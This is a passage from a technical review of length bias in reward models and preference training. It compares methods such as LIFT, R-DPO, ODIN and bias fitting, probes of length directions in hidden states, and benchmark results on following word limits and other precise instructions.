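LIFT-plus, which adds preference pairs with length limits, produced the opposite failure. Each cell gives the share of limits met, the average word count and the share of comparisons won.

| Starting model | "Or less" | "Or more" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 86.78% / 107 / 1.37% | 99.88% / 550 / 5.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 98.75% / 6.62 / 0.25% | 99.75% / 664 / 9.73% |
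| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% / 24 / 2.99% | 99.88% / 303 / 26.48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100% / 35 / 1.00% | 99.88% / 413 / 33.67% |

The policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Base wrote an average of 6.62 words under upper limits that averaged 180. It met 98.75% of the limits but won only 2 of 802 comparisons. Yuan and colleagues give an example of a useless answer that meets its limit. Asked for help with handwriting in 20 words or less, their model wrote only "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!"

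These policies have excellent compliance, with three of the four sums above 198%, but they seem to have learned that "less" means very short and "more" means long, with little regard for the number. The policy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept every answer under 100 words, and 90% of them to 64 or fewer.

LIFT-plus reward models built from Llama-3.1-8B-Base did well on the length test. But that test only compares rewrites of a full answer, so it doesn't show whether a reward model would score a seven-word answer above both, and a policy can produce answers that short during training. Cai and colleagues didn't train a policy on a LIFT-plus reward model, so it is only a guess that doing so would lead to the same collapse.

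Training on this kind of data doesn't always cause the collapse. Yuan and colleagues' LIFT policies averaged between 140 and 161 words on the same 802 upper-limit prompts and broke 2.7% to 7.1% of the limits. Their training data included pairs in which both responses met the limit, which can teach a policy that shorter isn't always better. Cai and colleagues may have left such pairs out, as they did for their reward models. Yuan and colleagues also tested saved versions of each policy for quality during training and stopped if the win rate fell, so they would very likely have rejected a policy that wrote seven-word answers.

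The trained policies also followed most lower limits. After training with "at least" instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct broke 3.2% of them, compared with 19.8% after ordinary DPO. Its answers to prompts without a length limit became slightly shorter.

The policies also did not depend on one exact wording of the length limit. IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, has 22 prompts that set a maximum word count in ordinary phrasing. A LIFT policy trained from Llama-3-8B-Base broke 16.7% of those limits, while an ordinary DPO policy broke 63.6%.

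### A penalty on length

Length-regularised DPO (R-DPO) tries to fix long answers without any length instructions. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract $\alpha$ times the response's length in tokens from the reward. Carrying that through the DPO derivation gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}+\alpha|y_c|-\alpha|y_r|\right).$$

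Take the 70-word and 31-word answers again, count words as tokens, and set $\alpha$ to 0.01. The length terms differ by 0.39. At the start of training, ordinary DPO pushes with a strength of 0.5 whichever answer annotators chose. R-DPO pushes with 0.40 if they chose the longer one and 0.60 if they chose the shorter. (One version of Park and colleagues' paper prints the length terms with the opposite sign, which would encourage long answers, and Yuan and colleagues had to reverse it.)

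The penalty doesn't depend on the prompt, so it is the same whether the prompt says "or less" or "or more". In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the Llama-2-70B policy still broke 45.0% of upper limits with the penalty, far more than with LIFT. The next table compares R-DPO with response-conditioned DPO, which trains on pairs of prompts that share one response. The limit cells use the same format as before, and the first column of figures gives word counts and wins.

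| Starting model and method | No limit | "Or less" | "Or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, R-DPO | 583 / 40.4% | 8.4% / 637 / 34.5% | 99.4% / 683 / 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, response-conditioned | 208 / 45.4% | 82.0% / 177 / 44.1% | 99.9% / 319 / 45.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base, R-DPO | 466 / 49.1% | 27.7% / 519 / 47.9% | 93.4% / 540 / 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base, response-conditioned | 202 / 58.1% | 94.5% / 119 / 65.0% | 97.5% / 430 / 45.6% |
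| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, R-DPO | 235 / 34.2% | 90.9% / 131 / 31.9% | 78.4% / 238 / 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, response-conditioned | 228 / 44.6% | 100% / 108 / 50.8% | 100% / 263 / 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R-DPO | 216 / 42.6% | 87.0% / 151 / 43.8% | 97.0% / 247 / 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, response-conditioned | 205 / 64.3% | 100% / 90 / 64.7% | 99.9% / 280 / 59.9% |

As expected from a fixed length penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met slightly more upper length limits when trained with R-DPO than when trained with ordinary DPO (90.9% against 89.7%), but fewer lower limits (78.4% against 84.3%).

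Cai and colleagues write that R-DPO mainly shortens answers, but both Base policies wrote longer answers with R-DPO than with ordinary DPO, whether or not the prompt set a length limit. A sign error in how they applied the R-DPO formula could explain this, but it would make the Instruct policies' shorter answers to prompts without a limit hard to explain. Either way, these figures are a poor guide to what a working length penalty can do.

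Response-conditioned DPO is the only one of the four methods that meets most limits of both kinds and still wins a good share of comparisons. Three of its four policies used only about half to two-thirds of the words that the average upper limit allowed, so a mild version of the LIFT-plus tendency may remain. The benchmark can't show how closely the policies follow the specific number, because each request comes with only one limit. Shrinking every limit, as Yuan and colleagues did, would be a good test of this.

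### A judge told to like short answers

The win rates come from GPT-4o, which was prompted to judge adherence to the instruction, overall semantic quality, and conciseness. The "quality" score therefore partly rewards brevity, and a method that cuts answers from 517 words to 208 gets some credit just for being shorter. LLM judges usually favor longer answers, as Hu and colleagues found. Asking for conciseness might cancel that bias or overcorrect for it, but we can't tell which from the win rates.

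Comparing policies that write answers of similar length avoids much of this problem. On plain prompts, the R-DPO policy trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 235 words and had a win rate of 34.2%, while the response-conditioned policy averaged 228 words and had a win rate of 44.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the R-DPO policy averaged 216 words and won 42.6%, while the response-conditioned policy averaged 205 words and won 64.3%. The 11-word difference between the Llama policies can hardly explain their 22-point gap in win rate. However, the response-conditioned policies trained on more comparisons, which may explain some of their lead.

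### From DPO to a separate reward model

Long answers from a DPO policy are weak evidence about what a separate reward model would prefer. Park and colleagues found that DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in their training data, although the chosen responses were barely longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data). They then computed the reward implied by each policy, $\beta$ times its log-ratio. This reward had little or no relation to length on the training responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policies' own answers.

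Park and colleagues conclude that the implied reward picks up a length bias on unfamiliar text. They may be right, which would mean that a scorer can pass a test on ordinary pairs and still push a policy towards long answers. But some of the correlation between implied reward and length comes from how the reward is calculated. When a policy writes an answer, each token adds a log-ratio whose expected value can't be negative, so the total tends to grow with length even if the policy has no bias towards long answers.

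*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues, with a proof, that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length. A modified loss cut output length by 10% to 40% and improved performance. If that's correct, the training method could make a DPO policy wordy even though a reward model fitted to the same pairs would show less length bias.

Only the PPO experiment uses reward models directly. Cai and colleagues trained a Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct policy against six reward models and tested it on plain AlpacaEval prompts.

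| Reward model built from | Training | Wins | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Ordinary | 38.3% | 671 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | ODIN | 41.6% | 343 |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | Response-conditioned | 44.1% | 308 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Ordinary | 40.3% | 597 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | ODIN | 45.0% | 336 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Response-conditioned | 49.3% | 277 |

Replacing the ordinary reward model with the response-conditioned one shortened answers by 54% in both cases. The policy and the training algorithm stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the ordinary reward models' bias toward length carries over to the policy. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) also reports more concise policies from a less biased reward model. The win rates are less convincing because they come from the same judge, which favors conciseness. With about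 800 prompts, the smaller lead over ODIN (2.5 points) could also be chance.

None of these PPO prompts had a length limit. The policy started from an Instruct model, which may well have obeyed many limits already, but an ordinary reward model that scores about 50% on the length test would not reward it for continuing to do so. If that reward model ignores limits and favours long answers, weakening the drift penalty should make the policy meet fewer upper limits and more lower ones, until the two rates add up to about 100%.

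## Removing the length preference, and finding it inside the model

Ordinary reward models push policies towards long answers. Several methods remove this preference for length with some success, but there is little reason to expect the resulting models to follow length instructions, which require a preference that changes with the stated limit.

Cai and colleagues found that their LIFT-plus models obeyed length limits but still scored longer answers higher when the prompt set no limit. They also found that models trained with *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a method for removing length bias, usually judged quality better than ordinary models but barely followed length limits.

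### Splitting the score in two

An ODIN reward model has one output for quality and another for length. Both are weighted sums of the numbers in the same hidden state, and they add up to the full score:

$$r(x,y)=r_Q(x,y)+r_L(x,y).$$

In training, the full score has to predict the annotators' choices, as in an ordinary reward model. An extra term in the loss pushes everything related to length into the second output:

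$$\big|\rho(r_Q,\text{len})\big|-\rho(r_L,\text{len}).$$

Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of responses, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The term reaches its lowest value, −1, when the quality output has no linear relation to length and the length output follows length perfectly. Another term pushes the two sets of weights towards being perpendicular, so that the outputs use different parts of the hidden state. Setting all the quality weights to zero would satisfy both terms, so Chen and colleagues rescale the weights to prevent this.

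After training, they discard the length output and use only $r_Q$ as the policy's reward. If the 70-word handwriting answer scores 0.8 higher than the 31-word answer, and 0.5 of that comes from the length output, its lead during reinforcement learning is only 0.3.

On Cai and colleagues' length test, the ODIN models did little better than the ordinary ones, scoring between 48.7% and 57.7%. (The highest score is slightly above what guessing would usually produce, so one model may have had a faint ability to follow limits.)

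Scores near 50% are to be expected from ODIN's design. A quality output that works well should score two versions of the same answer about equally, and nothing in ODIN's training teaches it to favour one version when the prompt contains a length limit.

The discarded output $r_L$ could have helped with length instructions. If it tracks length, a developer could score responses by $r_Q - c\,r_L$ when the prompt contains "or less" and by $r_Q + c\,r_L$ when it contains "or more". With a large enough $c$, this hand-written rule would score almost perfectly on the length test. So an ODIN model can contain all the length information the test requires and still fail, because nothing connects that information to the instruction.

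### A correlation of zero can hide a preference

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on 22,065 OpenAssistant comparisons, starting from the language model Vicuna-7B. A rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 with the ordinary reward model to 0.01 with ODIN, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. They also trained policies on both kinds of reward model, and GPT-4 and a panel of eight students preferred the ODIN policies at similar answer lengths.

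The correlation overstates how much of the length preference ODIN removed. When annotators chose the longer response, the ordinary model was right 86.8% of the time and ODIN 82.4%. When they chose the shorter one, the ordinary model was right 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%. Annotators chose the longer response in 66% of pairs, so the ordinary model picked the longer response about 78% of the time and ODIN still picked it about 73% of the time. A model that was right 69% of the time on both kinds of pair would have picked it only 56% of the time.

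A model can favour longer answers to every prompt and still have a correlation of zero when all its scores are pooled. Here is an invented example with two prompts:

| Prompt | Shorter answer | Score | Longer answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 100 words | 1 | 200 words | 2 |
| Tax | 200 words | 0 | 300 words | 1 |

For both prompts, the longer answer scores one point higher. But across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, because the tax answers are longer and score lower on average. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same prompt, so the preference within each prompt is what affects the policy.

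Fein and colleagues found this problem in another method, which comes from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) and needs no retraining. It estimates how scores change with length among responses of similar length, then subtracts the trend. Fein and colleagues applied it to five reward models, each scoring 64 candidate answers to each of 512 prompts. The average size of the pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but within single prompts it was 0.10 before the correction and 0.12 after.

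ODIN doesn't always leave a preference for longer answers. In a later comparison on WebGPT's questions, it went slightly the other way.

### Letting the question set the weight of length

That comparison comes from *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025). They argue that removing the effect of length everywhere makes reward models less accurate, because people want long answers to some questions. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a broad topic may want plenty of detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a sentence or two.

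Their adaptive method keeps ODIN's two outputs and adds a third, which uses only the prompt and predicts how much length should count:

$$r(x,y)=r_Q(x,y)+a(x)\,r_L(x,y).$$

Training works much as in ODIN, with the same correlation and perpendicularity terms, but the quality and length outputs must also each predict the annotators' choices on their own. The important difference is that the length output stays in use after training, multiplied by $a(x)$.

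Bu and colleagues compared four reward models built from Vicuna-7B and trained on WebGPT. For one, they balanced the training data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. The last two columns give accuracy on pairs where annotators chose the longer response and on pairs where they chose the shorter one.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Longer one chosen | Shorter one chosen |
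|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 80.6% | 35.8% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 69.5% | 53.5% |

The accuracies imply that annotators chose the longer response in about 59% of these pairs. By the same arithmetic as before, the ordinary model chose it about 74% of the time, ODIN about 48% and the adaptive model about 60%. So only the adaptive model chose the longer response about as often as the annotators did.

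To check whether the weight varied with the question, Bu and colleagues took questions from several Reddit communities, including ones on cooking, baking and legal advice. They measured each model's accuracy after lengthening the chosen answer and shortening the rejected one, then again after doing the reverse. A large difference between the two accuracies means length has a strong effect. In the adaptive model, the effect was generally stronger in communities where people's ratings followed length more closely. In ODIN, it was small in every community.

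The gain in accuracy over the ordinary model is less consistent. With Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-13B as the starting model, the adaptive method was slightly less accurate than ordinary training (63.3% against 64.5%, and 62.9% against 63.3%), though still more accurate than ODIN or training on the balanced data. After reinforcement learning, GPT-4o preferred the adaptive model's policy in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary model's policy in 28%. Their answers averaged 228 and 261 words or tokens, respectively (Bu and colleagues don't give the unit).

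They did not test the method on stated numerical limits. It comes closer to following instructions than ODIN does, because it lets the effect of length depend on the prompt. If $a(x)$ became negative for "or less" and positive for "or more", the model could pass Cai and colleagues' length test.

But it would still handle many real limits badly. Under "80 words or less", length should not affect a comparison between answers of 31 and 70 words, because both fit, but it should decide one between answers of 70 and 90 words. Both comparisons have the same prompt and therefore the same $a(x)$. If $r_L$ rises linearly with length, the push towards the shorter answer is proportional to the gap in length, so it is stronger in the first comparison, where the gap is 39 words, than in the second, where it is 20. The network computes $r_L$ from the prompt and response together, so in principle it could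 learn an output whose slope changes at the limit, but the correlation term in the loss favours outputs that track length itself.

### Fitting the curve

Another weakness of ODIN's correlation term is that it only measures linear relations. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to learn the actual shape of the bias before removing it. Several of them also worked on the length test and response-conditioned training.

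Their method starts with an ordinary reward model that has a length bias. They then train a small second network whose only input is the number of tokens in a response. The network turns that number into 32 features and learns an output that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's scores. The resulting curve shows the score to expect from length alone.

In the last stage, the two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time. The reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. The small network then refits the curve, in case the bias has changed shape.

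The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, with a slight decline in places. A fixed penalty per token can't cancel a bias of that shape. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. Subtracting 0.01 points per token exactly removes the bonus from a 100-token answer. But a 300-token answer gained only 1 point from its length and loses 3, so its score ends up 2 points too low.

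Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data. With Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where the longer response was chosen and 56.9% of the others. Bias fitting changed these figures to 73.6% and 65.7%, which are closer together than ODIN's 78.6% and 59.5%. With Gemma2-9B, it almost eliminated the gap, changing the figures from 80.9% and 47.6% to 69.1% and 66.4%. Overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point with both models.

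The policies improved too. Zhao and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers, then had GPT-4 compare the selected answers with the starting model's and adjusted the results for length. With Qwen, bias fitting raised the adjusted win rate from 68.3% to 72.6% and shortened the selected answers from 148 to 125 tokens. With Gemma, it raised the win rate from 62.9% to 66.7% and shortened the answers from 179 to 123 tokens. ODIN reached 71.4% with Qwen and 63.5% with Gemma.

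This study also doesn't test whether the reward model follows a stated numerical limit. The closest result is on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions. Policies trained with DPO on the reward models' choices satisfied 19.0% of prompts instead of 17.4% with Qwen, and 19.6% instead of 18.0% with Gemma. IFEval covers many kinds of instruction, and Zhao and colleagues report only the overall score. The percentages are consistent with a set of 500 prompts, so each gain amounts to eight prompts, which could easily be chance.

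The small network never receives the prompt, so it can learn only one average curve for all prompts. Removing that curve can't make a reward model follow an instruction like "50 words or less", but it doesn't necessarily stop a model that already does. If upper and lower limits were equally common in the data, a reward model that followed them perfectly would favour short answers as often as long ones, so its average curve could be flat, leaving nothing to remove.

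But if most of the limits were upper limits, following them would look like a bias towards short answers, and the training would discourage it. ODIN's correlation term has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal correlation between score and length may not be zero, because some users explicitly ask for longer and more detailed answers.

### Length or information?

These methods all treat length as the thing to remove. Hu and colleagues argue that length affects judgments mainly because longer answers contain more information. They divide response quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measure by conditional entropy, an estimate of how much content the response adds given the prompt.

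The test used GPT-4 as both writer and judge. GPT-4 answered the 805 prompts in AlpacaEval normally, then again under other instructions, and compared each new answer with the normal one. A result of 50% would mean no preference.

Repeating the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with loosely related details also lost clearly, although their information scores were similar to those of normal answers. But when GPT-4 was free to vary the amount of information, detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons and concise ones 16.0%. Human judges had similar preferences, at 61.6% and 10.8%.

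So adding words alone doesn't make GPT-4 prefer an answer. The experiment can't rule out a separate effect of length, however, because repeating an answer three times also makes it worse to read. GPT-4 might slightly favor longer answers but penalize the repetition more.

The evidence for reward models is thinner. Hu and colleagues had ten reward models score the concise, normal and detailed answers, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. They call this length bias, but they also say the detailed answers contained more information, so a preference for either length or information could explain the scores. Scoring the tripled answers with the same ten models would have been more informative.

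The newer reward models gave lower scores to Fein and colleagues' padded maths answers, even though the padding added explanation and context, and therefore presumably information. The value of extra information must at least depend on the question. Someone who wants the answer to a school maths problem may have little use for another 300 words.

If Hu and colleagues are right about reward models, that would help explain why a strong length bias doesn't help them follow length instructions. A length limit applies to the number of words, regardless of their content. A dense answer and a rambling one, each 160 words long, both break "150 words or less", but a model that scores information would score them very differently.

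### Encoding length and using it

Three claims about what happens inside a reward model are easy to confuse: that it encodes length (its hidden state contains information about how long the response is), that length influences its score, and that it compares the length with a number in the prompt. The comparison requires encoding length in some form, but a model can encode length without using it in the score, and it can use length in the score without comparing it with anything.

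Fein and colleagues' study provides evidence on the first two claims. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each maths problem 100 times to supply one right answer and one wrong one, then rewrite the right answer as a padded version at least two or three times as long. For each reward model, they averaged the hidden states at the last token over the padded right answers and subtracted the corresponding average for the concise right answers. They then scaled the difference to length 1, which gave a direction $p$ in the space of hidden states that points from concise towards padded.

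To remove the direction from a hidden state $h$, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

In the standard design, the score is $w\cdot h$ plus a constant, where $w$ holds the weights of the final layer. Removing the direction therefore lowers the score by

$$(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h).$$

The two factors correspond to the two claims. If $p\cdot h$ is reliably larger for padded answers than for concise ones, the model encodes something about length. If $w\cdot p$ is not zero, that information affects the score. Suppose $w\cdot p$ is 0.5, and $p\cdot h$ is 3 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one. The direction then gives the padded answer an advantage of $0.5\times(3-1)=1$ point, which disappears when the direction is removed.

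To check separately what the hidden states encode, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier on them to tell padded answers from concise ones. The last column of the table gives the classifier's performance, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other columns show how often the right answer scored above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Concise right answer | Padded right answer | Padded, direction removed | Classifier |
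|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 0.837 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 1.000 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 1.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 0.996 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 0.999 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, scored well on maths when the right answer was long only because it rewarded padding. Removing the length direction reduced its accuracy to below 50%. The other four models penalised padding. The AllenAI model did so most severely, losing 25 points of accuracy when the right answer was longer, and removing the direction recovered 19 of them. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the recovery was too small to be statistically significant.

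How well these models encode length doesn't match how much it influences their accuracy. All four newer models separate padded from concise answers almost perfectly, yet the effect of padding on their accuracy ranges from 7.5 to 25 points. DeBERTa has the weakest encoding and the largest effect, at 34 points. Training can reduce length bias without erasing the information about length, and the newer models evidently still have that information.

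Removing the length preference did little harm elsewhere. Accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a point in the newer models, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. For best-of-64 selection on AlpacaEval prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt. Removing it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. On maths problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007 and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, with nearly all of that gain coming from DeBERTa.

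The newer models do not penalise long answers in general. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, all four gave somewhat higher scores to longer responses, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Some of this preference may be justified, if the better responses there are longer. The penalty in the maths test may apply mainly to padding, or to long answers to simple questions.

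It is therefore unclear whether the direction represents length itself. The padded answers were longer, but they were also wordier in style, with more explanation and context. A classifier could separate them from the concise ones by style alone, and the difference in length was so large that even a classifier that used length would only need a rough estimate. The AlpacaEval direction is better because the answers differed only in how long they happened to be, but long answers still tend to say more. Zhang, Du and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can represent actual length. They predicted the length of each response from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hidden states, though that is a language model and not a reward model.

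### Comparing the length with a limit

None of Fein and colleagues' prompts set a length limit, so their results can't show whether a reward model compares length with a limit. A length direction alone isn't enough for this comparison. The final layer has the same weights $w$ for every prompt, so if $p\cdot h$ simply follows length, the direction adds the same bonus or penalty for length whether the prompt says "or less" or "or more".

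To obey both instructions, the hidden state has to contain something else, such as a signal for whether the response fits the limit. For a response of length $\ell$ and a limit of $n$ words, that signal could follow

$$s\,(\ell-n),$$

where $s$ is −1 for "or less" and +1 for "or more". It is positive when the response is comfortably within the limit and negative when it breaks it. (A good reward model would also level off once the response fits.) The signal multiplies something from the prompt by something from the response, so the model can't get it by adding a length score to a prompt score. Earlier layers have to compute it before the final layer produces the score.

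Ordinary preference pairs provide almost no training signal for this, and the near-50% length accuracies suggest that the ordinary models hadn't learned it. The response-conditioned models learned at least a rough version, since their scores depended on the number in the length limit.

The evidence therefore supports the claims that many reward models encode something close to length and that it influences their scores. For ordinary models, the available evidence is against the third claim, that they apply this information to a length instruction. So when Cai and colleagues conclude that reward models "lack explicit awareness" of length, they are probably describing this failure rather than a lack of information about length. But the evidence comes from different models. Fein and colleagues examined finished reward models from Skywork, AllenAI and OpenAssistant, while Cai and colleagues trained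 their own on a few thousand pairs, and neither group ran the other's test.

A more direct experiment would find a length direction in an early or middle layer of a reward model and shift the hidden state along it to represent a longer response, leaving the text unchanged. Shifting the final layer wouldn't help, because the score would change by $w\cdot p$ whatever the prompt. In a model that applies the limit, a shift that takes the represented length past the limit should lower the score when the prompt says "or less" and raise it when the prompt says "or more". In an ordinary model, the shift should move the score in the same direction for both prompts.

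## Stronger reward models on precise instructions, and checking length with a program

Most of the reward models that scored close to 50% on Cai and colleagues' length test were trained on a few thousand preference pairs, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. Much stronger models are available, some trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs. The closest evidence on these stronger models comes from benchmarks that mix length limits with other precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

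### One compliant answer among four

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, includes a Precise Instruction Following set of 160 prompts. Each combines a real user's request to a chatbot with a constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The constraints come from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which studies how well policies follow such constraints.

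Five strong language models wrote the responses, and a verifier function (a short program that checks a constraint exactly) separated those that met the constraint from those that didn't. Each test item has one response that does and three that don't. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the compliant response highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

A response that breaks the constraint might still deserve a higher score than one that follows it, if it is better in other ways. To avoid this, Malik and colleagues took all four responses in an item from the same language model and checked by hand that following the constraint hadn't made the response worse in other ways. They also dropped the strictest constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

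| Model | Kind | Precise instructions | Average over all six skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 66.3% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 61.9% | 79.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 50.0% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 44.4% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 41.9% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 41.9% | 76.1% |
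| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 37.2% | 76.7% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 35.0% | 72.5% |

These are 8 of the 21 models in the paper's main results, and 15 of the 21 scored between 35% and 50%. (The paper's introduction puts leading models below 40% on this set, but only three of the 21 are.)

All of these models beat guessing. On 160 items the standard error for a guesser is about 3.4 points, so even 35.0% is almost three standard errors above 25%. A model that follows the constraint in a share $f$ of items and guesses in the rest has an expected score of $0.5+0.5f$ on a two-way test and $0.25+0.75f$ with four responses. On this assumption, 66.3% is equivalent to about 78% on a two-way test, 41.9% to about 61%, and 35.0% to about 57%. These are better than the roughly 52% typical of Cai and colleagues' models, but most models on the list are only slightly better.

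Some of the accuracy above 25% may come from fixed preferences rather than from following the constraint. Each set of four responses appears with only one constraint, so a reward model that always gives higher scores to responses with emojis would get the emoji items right. Scoring the same responses under the opposite constraint would expose this.

Using a larger model doesn't seem to help. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct on the same 350,000 or so pairs, and the larger one scored slightly lower (41.9% against 44.4%). How the starting model was trained may matter more. With the same data, reward models built from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B both scored 36.2%, while those built from the Instruct versions both scored 44.4%. In the length test, starting from an Instruct model made little difference,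 perhaps because those reward models were trained on so few pairs.

Newer LLM judges do better on the same 160 prompts. When Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran them for *IF-RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4% and GPT-5 mini 71.3%. The Skywork model that led the earlier table scored 64.4%, getting three fewer items right than in Malik and colleagues' run.

A judge can also improve a lot without training. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model study a judge's decisions on 100 of the prompts and write general guidance for judging such cases. On the remaining prompts, the guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 45.0% to 76.1%, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 30.0% to 42.8%. The DeepSeek model could evidently detect many violations that it had previously missed or not penalized. But the constraint decides the winner in every item of this set, so the guidance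 may mostly have taught the judge to pick whichever response meets the constraint, which would be a poor rule for ordinary requests.

### Ranking responses by the constraints they meet

Wen and colleagues' own benchmark is harder because it requires ranking several responses, not just picking the best one. It has 842 instructions, with an average of about five constraints and seven responses each. One language model wrote all the responses to a given instruction, as in RewardBench 2. Human annotators, or a program where one was available, checked every response against every constraint.

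The benchmark ranks one response above another only if the first meets every constraint the second meets and at least one more. It doesn't rank a response that keeps to the word limit but lacks a required heading against one that has the heading but runs too long.

Wen and colleagues measure agreement by Kendall correlation. Ignoring ties, this is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A correlation of 0.6 means about 80% of pairs are ranked correctly.

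The task has two versions. In the first, the judge gets a checklist and decides whether each response meets each constraint. People scored 0.755, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.609. In the second, the judge has no checklist and must assess the responses as a whole. An ordinary reward model can do only the second version, since it produces a single score.

The highest-scoring dedicated reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.133, or about 57% of pairs ranked correctly. Gemini 3 Flash, also without a checklist, reached 0.513, or about 76% of pairs. This is a fairer comparison than the human score of 0.755, because the people had the checklist.

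The reward models' low scores are partly due to conflicting instructions rather than difficulty with precision. In some items, a system prompt (standing instructions from a developer) conflicts with the user's request, for example by requiring exactly one sentence when the user asks for at least two. The benchmark treats following the system prompt as correct. On one group of instructions where such conflicts are frequent, the Skywork model's correlation was −0.489, so it usually preferred the response that followed the user's request. These items lower its average, but its correlation on single requests was still only 0.153.

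A preference for length could also produce correlations near zero. The better response is the longer one in 49.35% of the benchmark's pairs, so always scoring the longer response higher would give a correlation of about −0.01. A reward model whose scores depended much more on length than on the constraints would get a similar result. InternLM2-20B-Reward's correlation was 0.040, which a preference for length could explain, but so could other irrelevant preferences.

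Another possible reason is that an ordinary reward model scores a response without first working through the constraints. Reasoning first does help LLM judges. With a checklist, GLM-4.6 reached 0.422 when it could reason at length and 0.284 when it couldn't. But the benchmark also includes three reward models that write out an assessment before their verdict, and they scored only between 0.020 and 0.072, so reasoning is evidently not enough if the model has learned to look for other things.

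These rankings matter in practice. Wen and colleagues collected eight responses to each of 300 new prompts and had each model pick the best. Gemini 3 Flash's picks met 85.4% of the constraints, and the Skywork model's met 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose overall rankings on the benchmark had a correlation of exactly zero, picked responses that met 79.6%. So Skywork, the best dedicated reward model, did about two percentage points better than what was probably close to a random choice.

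### No separate score for length

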